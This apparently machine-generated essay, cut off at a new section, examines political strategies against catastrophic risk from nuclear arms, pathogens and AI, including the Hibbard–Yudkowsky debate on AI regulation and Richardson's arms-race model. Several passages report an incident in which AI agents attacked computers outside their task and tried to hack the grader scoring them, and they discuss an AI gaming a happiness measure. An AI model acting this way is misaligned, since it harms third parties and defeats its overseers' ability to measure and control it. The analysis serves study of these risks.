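# Political strategies for reducing catastrophic risk from advanced technology

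## What political strategies add to technical safety work

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill more people than most wars have. Technical safety work tries to reduce this danger by changing the technology itself. For example, engineers put locks on warheads, seal laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and train AI systems to refuse requests for help with weapons. Political strategies change the conditions under which people build and use the technology, meaning who may own it, how much pressure its makers face from rivals, who may inspect their work and who can stop them. These strategies include democratic control, restraint between rivals, treaties, limits on secret military programmes, opposition to military use, courts and, most ambitiously, some form of world authority.

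Political measures cannot replace engineering. A law that allows only controllable AI systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 30 writers, concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. Delaying AI development helps only if engineers use the time to make it safer. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense to him, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weaker ones of that time. He now favours slowing down, since current models are worth studying. Political strategies are still useful because a technically safe design can end in disaster. Some critics of technical fixes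 make the stronger claim that politics has to come before engineering, but the case for political strategies does not depend on it.

### What the dangers are

Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or disempowers a large part of humanity. The usual example is a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which might kill hundreds of millions of people but would leave survivors. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pathogen engineered to infect and kill everyone would be an existential risk. The difference matters for politics because institutions mostly improve by trial and error, which requires survivors who can learn from a disaster and write a better treaty.

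Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A 2026 incident involving two AI companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, illustrates how that work can fail. By Amodei's account, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do, and tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI but has reported milder incidents of its own, fears that a more capable group with the same tendencies could do catastrophic harm.

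Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would outdo the best people at physics, law, programming and military planning, not just at a single task such as chess. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power, as many leaders of AI companies expect. Other researchers doubt it.

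### How a safe design can still end in catastrophe

Alignment makes a system do what somebody intends, but it doesn't settle whose intentions the system follows. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their glossary, where the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. An aligned system can therefore still do harm if its owner wants it to, just as a nuclear missile that never goes off by accident can still destroy the city its owner targets. Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Such safeguards can stop a customer, but not the company itself or a government that takes the model over, because whoever controls a model can train it not to refuse.

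The remedies here have to act on the owner. Treaties can ban a weapon, scientists and companies can refuse the help the owner needs, and courts can punish a leader who orders an attack. These all work least well against an owner powerful enough to ignore them.

Many developers mean no harm and know which precautions to take, but skip some because a rival is close behind. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and governments face a similar choice if they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions. The result is a race to the bottom, in which competition leads everyone to cut safety a little further. Better engineering helps only if it makes precautions quick to carry out, because a developer in a race has a reason to drop anything that slows it down. The political remedy is to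 slow all the rivals together, through a law that binds every company in a country, a treaty between governments, or reciprocal restraint, in which one side announces and makes a limited concession and continues if the other responds with its own.

Writers disagree about how much companies can do for safety without being forced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that competition can also raise safety standards. He asks new recruits who joined Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, and Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long run. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, notes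 that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei also wants legislation, so they disagree more about how far to trust companies' own proposals than about whether rules should bind companies.

Secrecy causes trouble even when the developer has done everything right, because outsiders cannot tell a safe hidden programme from an unsafe one. They cannot catch its mistakes, and a rival government will tend to assume the worst. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, and often withhold their training data and internal test results. They have some good reasons for this, such as keeping the models secure. But employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful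 to launch safely (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), and the public cannot judge whether they are right. In military programmes, the law often forbids disclosure.

Political strategies can open a closed programme to scrutiny through inspection, oversight by legislators with access to secrets, and legal protection for insiders who report wrongdoing. For AI companies, Amodei proposes outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to allow this. But inspectors who see enough to judge a design may also learn enough to copy it, and both companies and armies give that as a reason to keep them out.

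Even an open and careful developer leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. At present, the developer often decides. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies frequently set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their own policies, and that no established mechanism exists for checking these decisions before a release. The harm may fall on other people, sometimes in other countries. If a project had a one in a thousand chance of killing most of humanity, its investors might accept those odds for the profit, while a farmer on another continent would face the same odds with no share of the profit and no vote. Citizen panels and legislatures can give people a say before the risk is taken, and courts can make the developer pay for harm afterwards. Their authority is mostly limited to one country, which is one reason some people want a world authority. Under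 any of these arrangements, a majority that accepts a risk still imposes it on the people who reject it.

### Rivals, dual use and the law

Fear between states hinders nearly all these remedies. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Nuclear forces in 2026 are an example, since China, the United States and Russia can each describe building more weapons as a precaution. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, expect China's growing arsenal to reach 1,500 warheads by 2035. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, argues that this growth pushes the United States and then Russia to build more, and that governments find planned increases hard to stop.

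Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes President Trump describing the problem to Fox News in November 2026. He said he would love China to stop building, but the Chinese ask in return whether he will give up 2,000 American weapons, and he finds that hard. The security dilemma applies to states that arm out of fear. If a state arms to gain an advantage, its rival's reassurances will not stop it, and outsiders often cannot tell which kind of state they face. Researchers at Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, say China's motives for its buildup are still uncertain.

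Dual-use technologies, which people can use for good purposes but also misuse to cause harm, are harder to regulate. For example, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also, with more processing, make material for a bomb. A complete ban on enrichment would therefore deprive countries of a way to fuel their own reactors, and an inspector who finds centrifuges can't conclude from them alone that a country has a weapons programme. Much of biology and nearly all of AI are dual-use.

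A treaty is a written agreement that binds its member states under international law. Verification is how those states check each other's compliance, for instance by inspection or satellite photography. Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to hear a case against a given state or person. Without it, a court cannot try the case, however strong the evidence is.

### The setting at the end of 2026

The nuclear treaties are in poor condition. New START, the last agreement that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. In September 2025, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, and President Trump at first called this a good idea. But the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired (Liang,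 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

That promise has no legal force, and neither side has the treaty's means of checking it. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that New START's verification system, when fully applied, let each party see the other's forces, and that losing it could lead to worst-case planning. No successor is in sight. The American government wants China included in any new arrangement, while China maintained in February that the United States and Russia must first cut their far larger arsenals. Kroenig and Marine write that there are no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

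The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Its 191 parties include five recognised nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons, which promise not to acquire them. The parties meet every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks and four drafts, they failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a closing document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a dispute over how to describe Iran's nuclear activities blocked the last efforts to reach agreement. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage. Iran's delegate answered that the United States, Britain, France and the allies under their nuclear protection were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to eliminate their arsenals. Negotiators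 had already removed a passage on human control over nuclear weapons. The treaty's obligations still apply, and the next review is due in 2031.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons, and their joint statement criticised the International Criminal Court. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient" because the three countries, along with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Lewis is less disappointed and thinks the new talks could start with a pledge by all three to stay under New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, which would require no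 cuts because all three are already below it.

AI has no comparable treaty to lose, and the competition is open. Segal describes a contest between the United States and China in which private companies increasingly rival states in power, and Karpf describes those companies as racing one another for market share and investors' money. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026. But in November Amodei rejected a halt, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone can sincerely hold both views, and a Chinese developer could likewise argue that the United States must not build it first. Still, there may be more room for agreement on AI than in nuclear arms control. Researchers at Perry World House suggest that worry about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risks, outside the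 traditional treaty talks.

Political measures have drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues observe that international coordination limits what a country may decide for itself, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can take years to negotiate. Segal warns that a government that oversteps in its dealings with AI companies would slow innovation and damage trust in its country's technology. A world authority with the power to stop a dangerous programme anywhere could also do great harm itself. The question is therefore which political measures lower the risk of catastrophe, how they do so, and what drawbacks they have.

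## The technoprogressive case against relying on technical fixes

Technoprogressivism is the view that people should develop technology, but under democratic control and with its costs, risks and benefits fairly shared. Its supporters doubt that engineers alone can make a dangerous technology safe, because most engineers work for companies and governments, which decide what to build and what to use it for. The main statements of this argument date from 2003 to 2008, long before today's AI systems existed, so we can now compare some of the predictions with what happened.

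### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and intelligent robots. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and usually a large government programme. Joy thought that much smaller groups could misuse the newer technologies, and that the resulting organisms or machines might copy themselves. An engineered virus, for instance, could keep spreading long after its maker lost control of it.

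Joy proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research on technologies that are too dangerous. The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, quotes Joy as calling for limits on "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Some libertarians opposed even that much regulation because they trusted private research and investment to produce defences against whatever dangers science created. Technoprogressives rejected both Joy's ban and the libertarians' trust in markets.

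### Carrico's middle course

The Extropians, a mostly libertarian group of futurists, were among the first known to use the word "technoprogressive", in 1999. They used it to mean removing political, cultural and biological limits on the individual. Dale Carrico, an American rhetorician, used it for a very different politics. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, a June 2005 essay on his blog Amor Mundi, he wrote that technology can be emancipating if legitimate democratic authorities regulate it and everyone with a stake in it gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits. Hughes had founded a technoprogressive think tank with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2004, and Carrico was a fellow there until 2008. Hughes used the label for the left wing of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human bodies and minds through technology, but Carrico refused to be called a transhumanist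 and expected that most technoprogressives in the United States would simply be progressive Democrats.

Carrico described his position as regulation "between relinquishment and resignation". The usual objection to Joy was that nobody could enforce a ban, so research would move to less scrupulous people in less regulated places. Carrico granted some of this, but pointed out that laws against murder do not end murder, yet nobody proposes to repeal them. He thought that if a ban really were humanity's only hope, people would have to attempt it, however hard. He rejected a ban mainly because people would lose benefits such as new medical treatments and cheap renewable energy.

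Carrico used "resignation" to mean leaving the outcome to the market in the belief that regulation cannot work. He argued that this has the same result as a ban, because both policies abandon the technology to whoever is least accountable. That seems too strong. Some countries will cheat on a ban on biological weapons, but there would probably be many more weapons programmes if everyone were free to run one. His comparison with murder supports the weaker claim that an imperfect law is better than none.

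To decide how much regulation a technology needs, he proposed a proportionate precautionary principle with three clauses:

1. People should always be cautious in the face of possible harm.
2. The more severe the risk, according to the consensus of the relevant science, the heavier the burden of justification on anyone who proposes to impose it or to leave it unreduced.
3. The process of assessing risks and justifications must be open, rest on evidence and involve everyone with a real stake in the question.

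The second clause makes this different from a rule of "when in doubt, don't". A company that wants to release a new microbe has to justify the risk, and so does a government that declines to build a tsunami warning system. Carrico thought the principle would often favour developing a technology, for example to deflect asteroids or track pandemics.

The principle gives less help where both sides carry a heavy burden of justification. Suppose an AI system might speed up the search for cancer drugs and might also help someone design a pathogen. Its developer has to justify releasing it, and a regulator who blocks it has to justify the delay to cancer patients, but the principle has no rule for weighing the two. Its reliance on scientific consensus is a bigger problem. Researchers still disagree about whether superintelligence is near and how dangerous it would be, so the burden on its developers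 would stay light until the disagreement ended, which might be too late. Carrico probably didn't see this as a defect, since he listed strong AI among the "idealized non-existing" devices that distract technology enthusiasts from politics.

Carrico's best-known claim is that politics comes before the "toypile", his word for the stock of gadgets on offer. He meant that people who praise or condemn "technology" are usually talking about the political arrangements that determine who gets it and what it does to them. The same surveillance camera can help a city find a lost child or a dictator find a dissident. Carrico also thought politics was insufficient on its own, writing that greater democracy and fairness would fail without technical progress to support them.

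Carrico's programme included a guaranteed basic income, universal health care and a democratic world federation. The basic income is less obviously connected to safety. Carrico wanted workers to be able to challenge an employer's abuses without fear of ruin, and a laboratory technician who can afford to quit is freer to report a dangerous experiment. It would probably make less difference at the leading AI companies, where many employees are already rich.

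### Hughes on regulation and on the end of the world

Hughes agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and thought even a slight chance of such a large disaster deserved action. He rejected a ban mainly because governments would never carry it out. After the Second World War, many scientists wanted every country to renounce nuclear weapons, but the countries that had the weapons thought their security depended on them. The growth of nuclear energy also meant any system of control had to allow peaceful reactors. Hughes expected bans on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to face the same obstacles. He also thought a ban could increase the danger. A laboratory cannot develop a smallpox vaccine if the law forbids all work on smallpox, and a society that gives up biotechnology has a weaker defence against new natural diseases.

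He welcomed codes of ethics and industry self-regulation as first steps that would buy time. Ultimately, he wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories in every country, with penalties for violators ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He took up the biologist George Church's idea that manufacturers should sell DNA synthesisers only to approved laboratories, fit them with electronic locators and program them to refuse to make dangerous pathogens. He also wanted a special tax on companies that profit from risky technologies, to pay for research on defences. He argued that private investors would not fund this research because there is little profit in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse.

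Hughes recognised that so much surveillance could threaten freedom, but he argued that the worst dangers come from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed countries. He added that an open society notices trouble sooner because unions, campaigners and independent experts can investigate and complain. Democracy therefore helps detect dangers as well as providing legitimacy.

The plan's weakness is that states have to agree to it, and much of the history Hughes recounts is of states refusing inspection. He writes that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. In fact, it remained a member but rejected a draft agreement on inspections, which still supports his point. He was also too pessimistic about inspecting AI. He thought that inspectors would have no "facility" to visit, but companies now train the strongest models in enormous data centres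 that are hard to hide. A finished model is easier to conceal, because it is a set of files that a thief can copy.

Hughes also examined why people reason poorly about catastrophe. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), he defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed, a redeemer will defeat the wicked, and a perfect world will follow. He found this pattern in early Christianity, Chinese peasant revolts and revolutionary socialism, and thought it also shaped modern hopes and fears about technology. His lecture *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008) named over-optimism, over-pessimism, fatalism and messianism as the resulting biases.

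Fatalism and messianism bear most on political strategies. Fatalists believe that paradise or disaster will come whatever anyone does, so they see no use in new laws. Messianists rely on a small group of rescuers and therefore consider new laws unnecessary. Hughes put the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small US non-profit, among the messianists because its researchers hoped to protect humanity by building a benevolent superintelligence themselves.

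A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true, so this kind of diagnosis can't settle how dangerous AI is. Hughes offered it only as a way to separate grounded assessments of risk from the emotional baggage that comes with them. Writers still use the comparison. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces today's promises that technology will repair the world and extend life back to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The blog New Savanna (2026) notes a difference from the Millerites, American Christians who expected the Second Coming in the 1840s. They could only wait for it, whereas the heads of AI companies are building the thing they predict, so when these executives call it inevitable, they are partly describing their own plans.

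### Hibbard's critique of the Singularity Institute

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had applied similar reasoning to AI in 2003. The Singularity Institute was then writing guidelines for "Friendly AI", an AI that would stay benevolent even as it improved itself far beyond human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, expected that any rules Congress enforced would be unworkable. He also thought they were unnecessary, because he believed the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get safety right. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

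His argument started with ownership. Individual researchers might have the important ideas, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy the ideas or read about them. The most powerful AIs would therefore run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, not on a researcher's desktop. This was a good prediction, since in 2026 the companies with the strongest models are very rich or have very rich backers, and they spend billions of dollars on computing.

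Hibbard expected governments to seize an important breakthrough if they could not buy it. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he cites George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it. But Hibbard adds that officials later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography research, so the case also suggests that a state may be unable to keep an idea to itself for long.

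Hibbard's next premise was that machines would be given their owners' aims. Corporations would build AIs to pursue profit, and governments would build them to pursue political and military power. Owners do choose what their systems are trained for, but Hibbard assumed that the training would work, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed that it doesn't always. An owner who wants only profit may end up with a machine that pursues something else, which is a different danger from the one Hibbard had in mind.

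Finally, Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force these organisations to build AI that protects everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor development and enforce rules, which he compared to those on unsafe cars, household chemicals and pollution. He exaggerated in saying that only a public movement could do this, since several AI companies added safeguards against biological weapons after their own tests gave them reason to worry. But he had good reason to want enforceable rules, because it is unclear whether companies will keep voluntary measures when they become expensive.

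The argument also has some internal tension. Hibbard predicted that rich and powerful people would try to manipulate the arrival of superintelligence to protect their position. If they can do that, they can presumably also lobby the legislature that writes the rules. He answered that the public movement would have to be aggressive, like the consumer and environmental movements. Those movements won important laws against wealthy opponents, though usually after people had suffered visible harm.

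### Yudkowsky's reply: accidents and conflicts of interest

Hibbard posted his critique to two mailing lists, where the debate continued for most of May. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He thought there was nothing to fight over, and that people competing to set an AI's values were competing over who would get to commit suicide. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values, he argued, could just as easily give it a fair set that represented all of humanity, and anyone who did not know how would cause a disaster whatever values they intended.

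He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected them all:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- Their power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory of how to build them.
- They improve gradually, with no sudden leap by the first to improve itself.
- Anyone can specify an AI's morality reliably.
- Government officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
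- The design involves choices that officials can understand and over which society has a real conflict of interest with the builders.

In his rejoinder of 11 May 2003, Hibbard denied making some of these assumptions and said he had never called safe AI easy to build. On the competence of officials, he replied that governments already regulate the design of nuclear power stations. But engineers can explain to an inspector why a reactor is safe, whereas nobody can yet examine a large AI model and determine its aims with confidence. Yudkowsky's doubt about officials is therefore still reasonable, and it applies to the companies' own experts too.

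Hibbard's argument about conflicts of interest was stronger. Someone who could build a fair AI might not choose to. A company might prefer an AI that maximised its profits, and an army might prefer one that won wars, even if both knew how to build something better for everyone else. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone with enough understanding to build a Friendly AI would use it for something so "small and mean". But this is a guess about the researchers' character, and Hibbard argued that a wealthy organisation would control the machine whatever their character.

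Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, thought the disagreement was largely about how fast AI would advance. As Hibbard's message of 26 May 2003 quotes him, Goertzel distinguished a hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself very quickly after a radical insight, from a soft takeoff, in which AI advances gradually. Regulation and careful review could help in a soft takeoff, but there might be no time for them in a hard one. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring. Yudkowsky's position was closer to Goertzel's than it sounds, because he had already written that AI without rapid self-improvement might be a matter of "ordinary politics".

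Hibbard expected the first truly intelligent machines to be decades away, and superintelligence to take years or decades more. He thought regulation would be counterproductive until somebody made a breakthrough, and that once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, frightened voters would demand action. Legislatures have begun to write AI laws as the systems have improved. Progress up to 2026 has also looked more like a soft takeoff than a hard one, with several companies releasing better models each year. But if superintelligence is as close as many AI company leaders expect, waiting for public alarm leaves little time to pass a law, hire inspectors and negotiate with other countries.

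### The challenge to name one regulation

On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough for a government to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said that no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard replied on 29 May with a draft, and said that professionals would need to refine it because he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

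The draft covered any machine that could learn and perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial value, meaning the only thing it was rewarded for. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. People could apply for exemptions for harmless learning systems above the limit, and courts would settle disputes.

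He described two ways to enforce it. The strict version would allow only a government project like the Manhattan Project to develop learning machines above the limit. Powerful chips would contain a device to detect when they were linked into a large cluster, and would stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers, and treaties would extend the system to other countries. The looser version would also license private projects. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and designers would have to prove that they were complying.

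Parts of this look sensible today. Large computing clusters are still among the easiest things for a regulator to find, and Amodei's 2026 proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies resembles Hibbard's looser version. But Hibbard's numerical limit, meant for giant machines, would now cover many ordinary servers, because a single high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 simple operations per second. He partly anticipated this problem, warning that a cheap new type of computer or a much more efficient AI program could undermine the scheme.

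In a passage quoted in Hibbard's reply of 30 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the happiness rule with a drug that made people euphoric, or by filling the world with "tiny little micromachined mannequins" that had happy faces. The AI would seem to work well while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, so tests would not reveal the fault. Hibbard replied that this would be stupid behaviour, and that a truly intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and useful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

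Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A very intelligent machine would understand that people don't want to be replaced by mannequins, but it wouldn't necessarily want what they want. Hibbard cares about his wife and not just the sound of her voice, but his draft rewarded the machine for the signs of happiness. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident tried to break into the grader that scored them, a small example of a system pursuing the measure of success instead of success itself.

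In his message of 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He thought politicians backed by indignant voters would lack the humility to survive an encounter with superintelligence, and he considered Hibbard's draft an example of the kind of fatal mistake they would make. Hibbard answered that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. In a note he later added to his original critique, he accused the institute of contempt for the general public and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

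The draft does show how a law could do harm by requiring everyone to adopt the same mistaken design. A private laboratory with a bad theory also endangers people, but its competitors are free to try something else. Yet legislators can write many regulations without a theory of how to build a good AI. They can order companies to report accidents, admit inspectors or stop a training run until they have answered an inspector's questions, and they can do so because they recognize how little they know. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against rules that prescribe a design than against rules that require caution.

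He also had no good answer to the problem of enforcement, since even a perfect design would not stop rivals from ignoring it. Hibbard (2006) publicly asked him how the world would come to use the institute's friendly design if governments did not require it, and whether the institute intended to build its AI first and take over before governments could react.

Each man later moved some way towards the other's concerns. By 2012 Hibbard was working on the technical problem and accepted that nobody could write down an accurate summary of human values, though he still considered the political problems harder. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI models, a form of relinquishment that governments would enforce.

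### When the legitimate owner loses control

Even if Hibbard's movement succeeded completely, and an honest, elected government owned the only powerful AI project in the country, that government could still build a system it couldn't control, because winning an election doesn't give it the technical knowledge to make a machine obey. Hibbard's strict plan might even make an accident more likely to be fatal, since everything would depend on one project and its theory of safety.

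Hughes illustrates this with a story from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller presented calculations suggesting that the explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, consulted the physicist Arthur Compton, who suggested that it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a risk of three in a million or more. By the time of the test, the scientists had satisfied themselves that ignition was impossible. They worked for an elected government, but physics made the test safe, and the public had no say in how much risk was acceptable. A technoprogressive could reasonably answer that the project was secret and therefore not under democratic control in any useful sense. Openness would have let more people check the calculation, but it would not have changed the answer.

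The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a superintelligence that worked as intended would be a disaster for human freedom. He relies on the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit's account of domination. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Sparrow compares humanity under a friendly superintelligence to a well-treated pet.

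One reply is that a friendly AI would consult people and do only what they wanted. Sparrow answers that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can effectively challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. He doubts that designers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, and he thinks that even with such a guarantee, people would still depend on its goodwill.

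This argument supports the technoprogressives' claim that safety is partly a question of power. It also creates a difficulty for them, because a superintelligence built under democratic control would be just as much a master once it existed. Sparrow concludes that people who think superintelligence is a real prospect have strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it, which puts him closer to Joy than to Hibbard. The argument depends largely on people being unable to switch such a system off. If they could, it would be more like a powerful civil service than a master. Sparrow accepts the common assumption that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to restrain it. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the loss of freedom, but wants them to recognise it as a loss.

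### AlgorithmWatch and the harms of present systems

Some of the current writing closest to the technoprogressive argument does not use the term. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object that talk of superintelligence draws money and attention away from the question of who controls existing AI systems.

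They make three main criticisms. The first concerns technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide. Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who assume superintelligence is coming ask only how to align it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. In 2005, Carrico made much the same objection to claims of inevitability. It is a fair criticism of some company executives, but not of Sparrow or of Yudkowsky in 2023, who take superintelligence seriously and want people to stop working towards it.

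The second criticism is false precision. Some philosophers multiply a small probability of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and conclude that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability usually comes from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that the calculation tends to leave out more complicated routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a serious threat. These are good reasons to distrust the calculation, but the case for preventing a catastrophe does not depend on it, because a person can worry about one that would kill people alive today without counting future generations.

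They also describe an illusion of neutrality. Everyone opposes extinction, so a campaign against it can seem apolitical, while disputes about working conditions or discrimination require governments to take sides. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that this suits AI companies, because research on a distant danger does not threaten their profits. That may be true of research grants, but proposals to slow or halt development could cost the companies a great deal.

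Instead, they recommend assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, involving more people in decisions, and investigating particular harms. For instance, AlgorithmWatch has studied how chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation failed to protect regional candidates in Germany. Such work probably does little directly to prevent an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it can build up the inspectors, legal powers and habits of disclosure that a government would need to deal with either. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident raises questions for both camps, because researchers want to know why the agents attacked other people's computers, and the owners of those computers want to know who is responsible.

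## How arms races make dangerous technology more dangerous

Even an honest, elected government with a sound design for a dangerous technology may build more of it than it wants to, or build it faster than it believes is safe, if it thinks its rivals are close behind. In an arms race, each rival builds more or builds faster because the other does. Researchers have made simple mathematical models of both kinds of race. These models help to show which assumptions lead to gloomy conclusions and which to hopeful ones, but nobody can use them to forecast a real race.

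### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the best-known model of an arms race in 1919. He imagined two countries whose levels of armament, x and y, change according to two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The country adds arms in reaction to its rival's (ky) and cuts back because arms are expensive (−ax). It also adds a fixed amount for its own grievances and ambitions (g), even if the rival has no weapons. The second equation works the same way for the other country. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as measures of mutual fear, and a and b as "internal brakes".

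Suppose the two countries are alike. Their arms stop growing when the cost term balances the other two, at x = g/(a − k). With a = 1, g = 1 and a reaction k of 0.9, each country levels off at 10 units of arms. If k falls to 0.5, each levels off at only 2. The drop is so large because each country's purchases lead the other to buy more. When k is 0.9, one unit that a country buys because of a grievance leads its rival to buy 0.9, which leads the first country to buy another 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10. Halving the grievance g instead, with k still at 0.9, lowers the level only to 5. If k is at least as large as a, both countries keep arming until a war, a bankruptcy or an agreement stops them.

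One country can also greatly reduce both sides' arsenals by reacting less strongly, even if its rival does not change. If its rival's reaction stays at 0.9 and its own falls to 0.5, the rival settles at about 3.5 units and the less reactive country at about 2.7. Its generals will probably object to having fewer weapons than the rival.

Richardson tested his equations on the arms race before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The equations fitted well, but he had only a few years of spending figures. Later tests, including one that used data on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, have been less encouraging. Richardson said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. They are most useful for explaining why mutual fear can lead two sides to build far more weapons than their original quarrel would.

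### Racing by cutting corners

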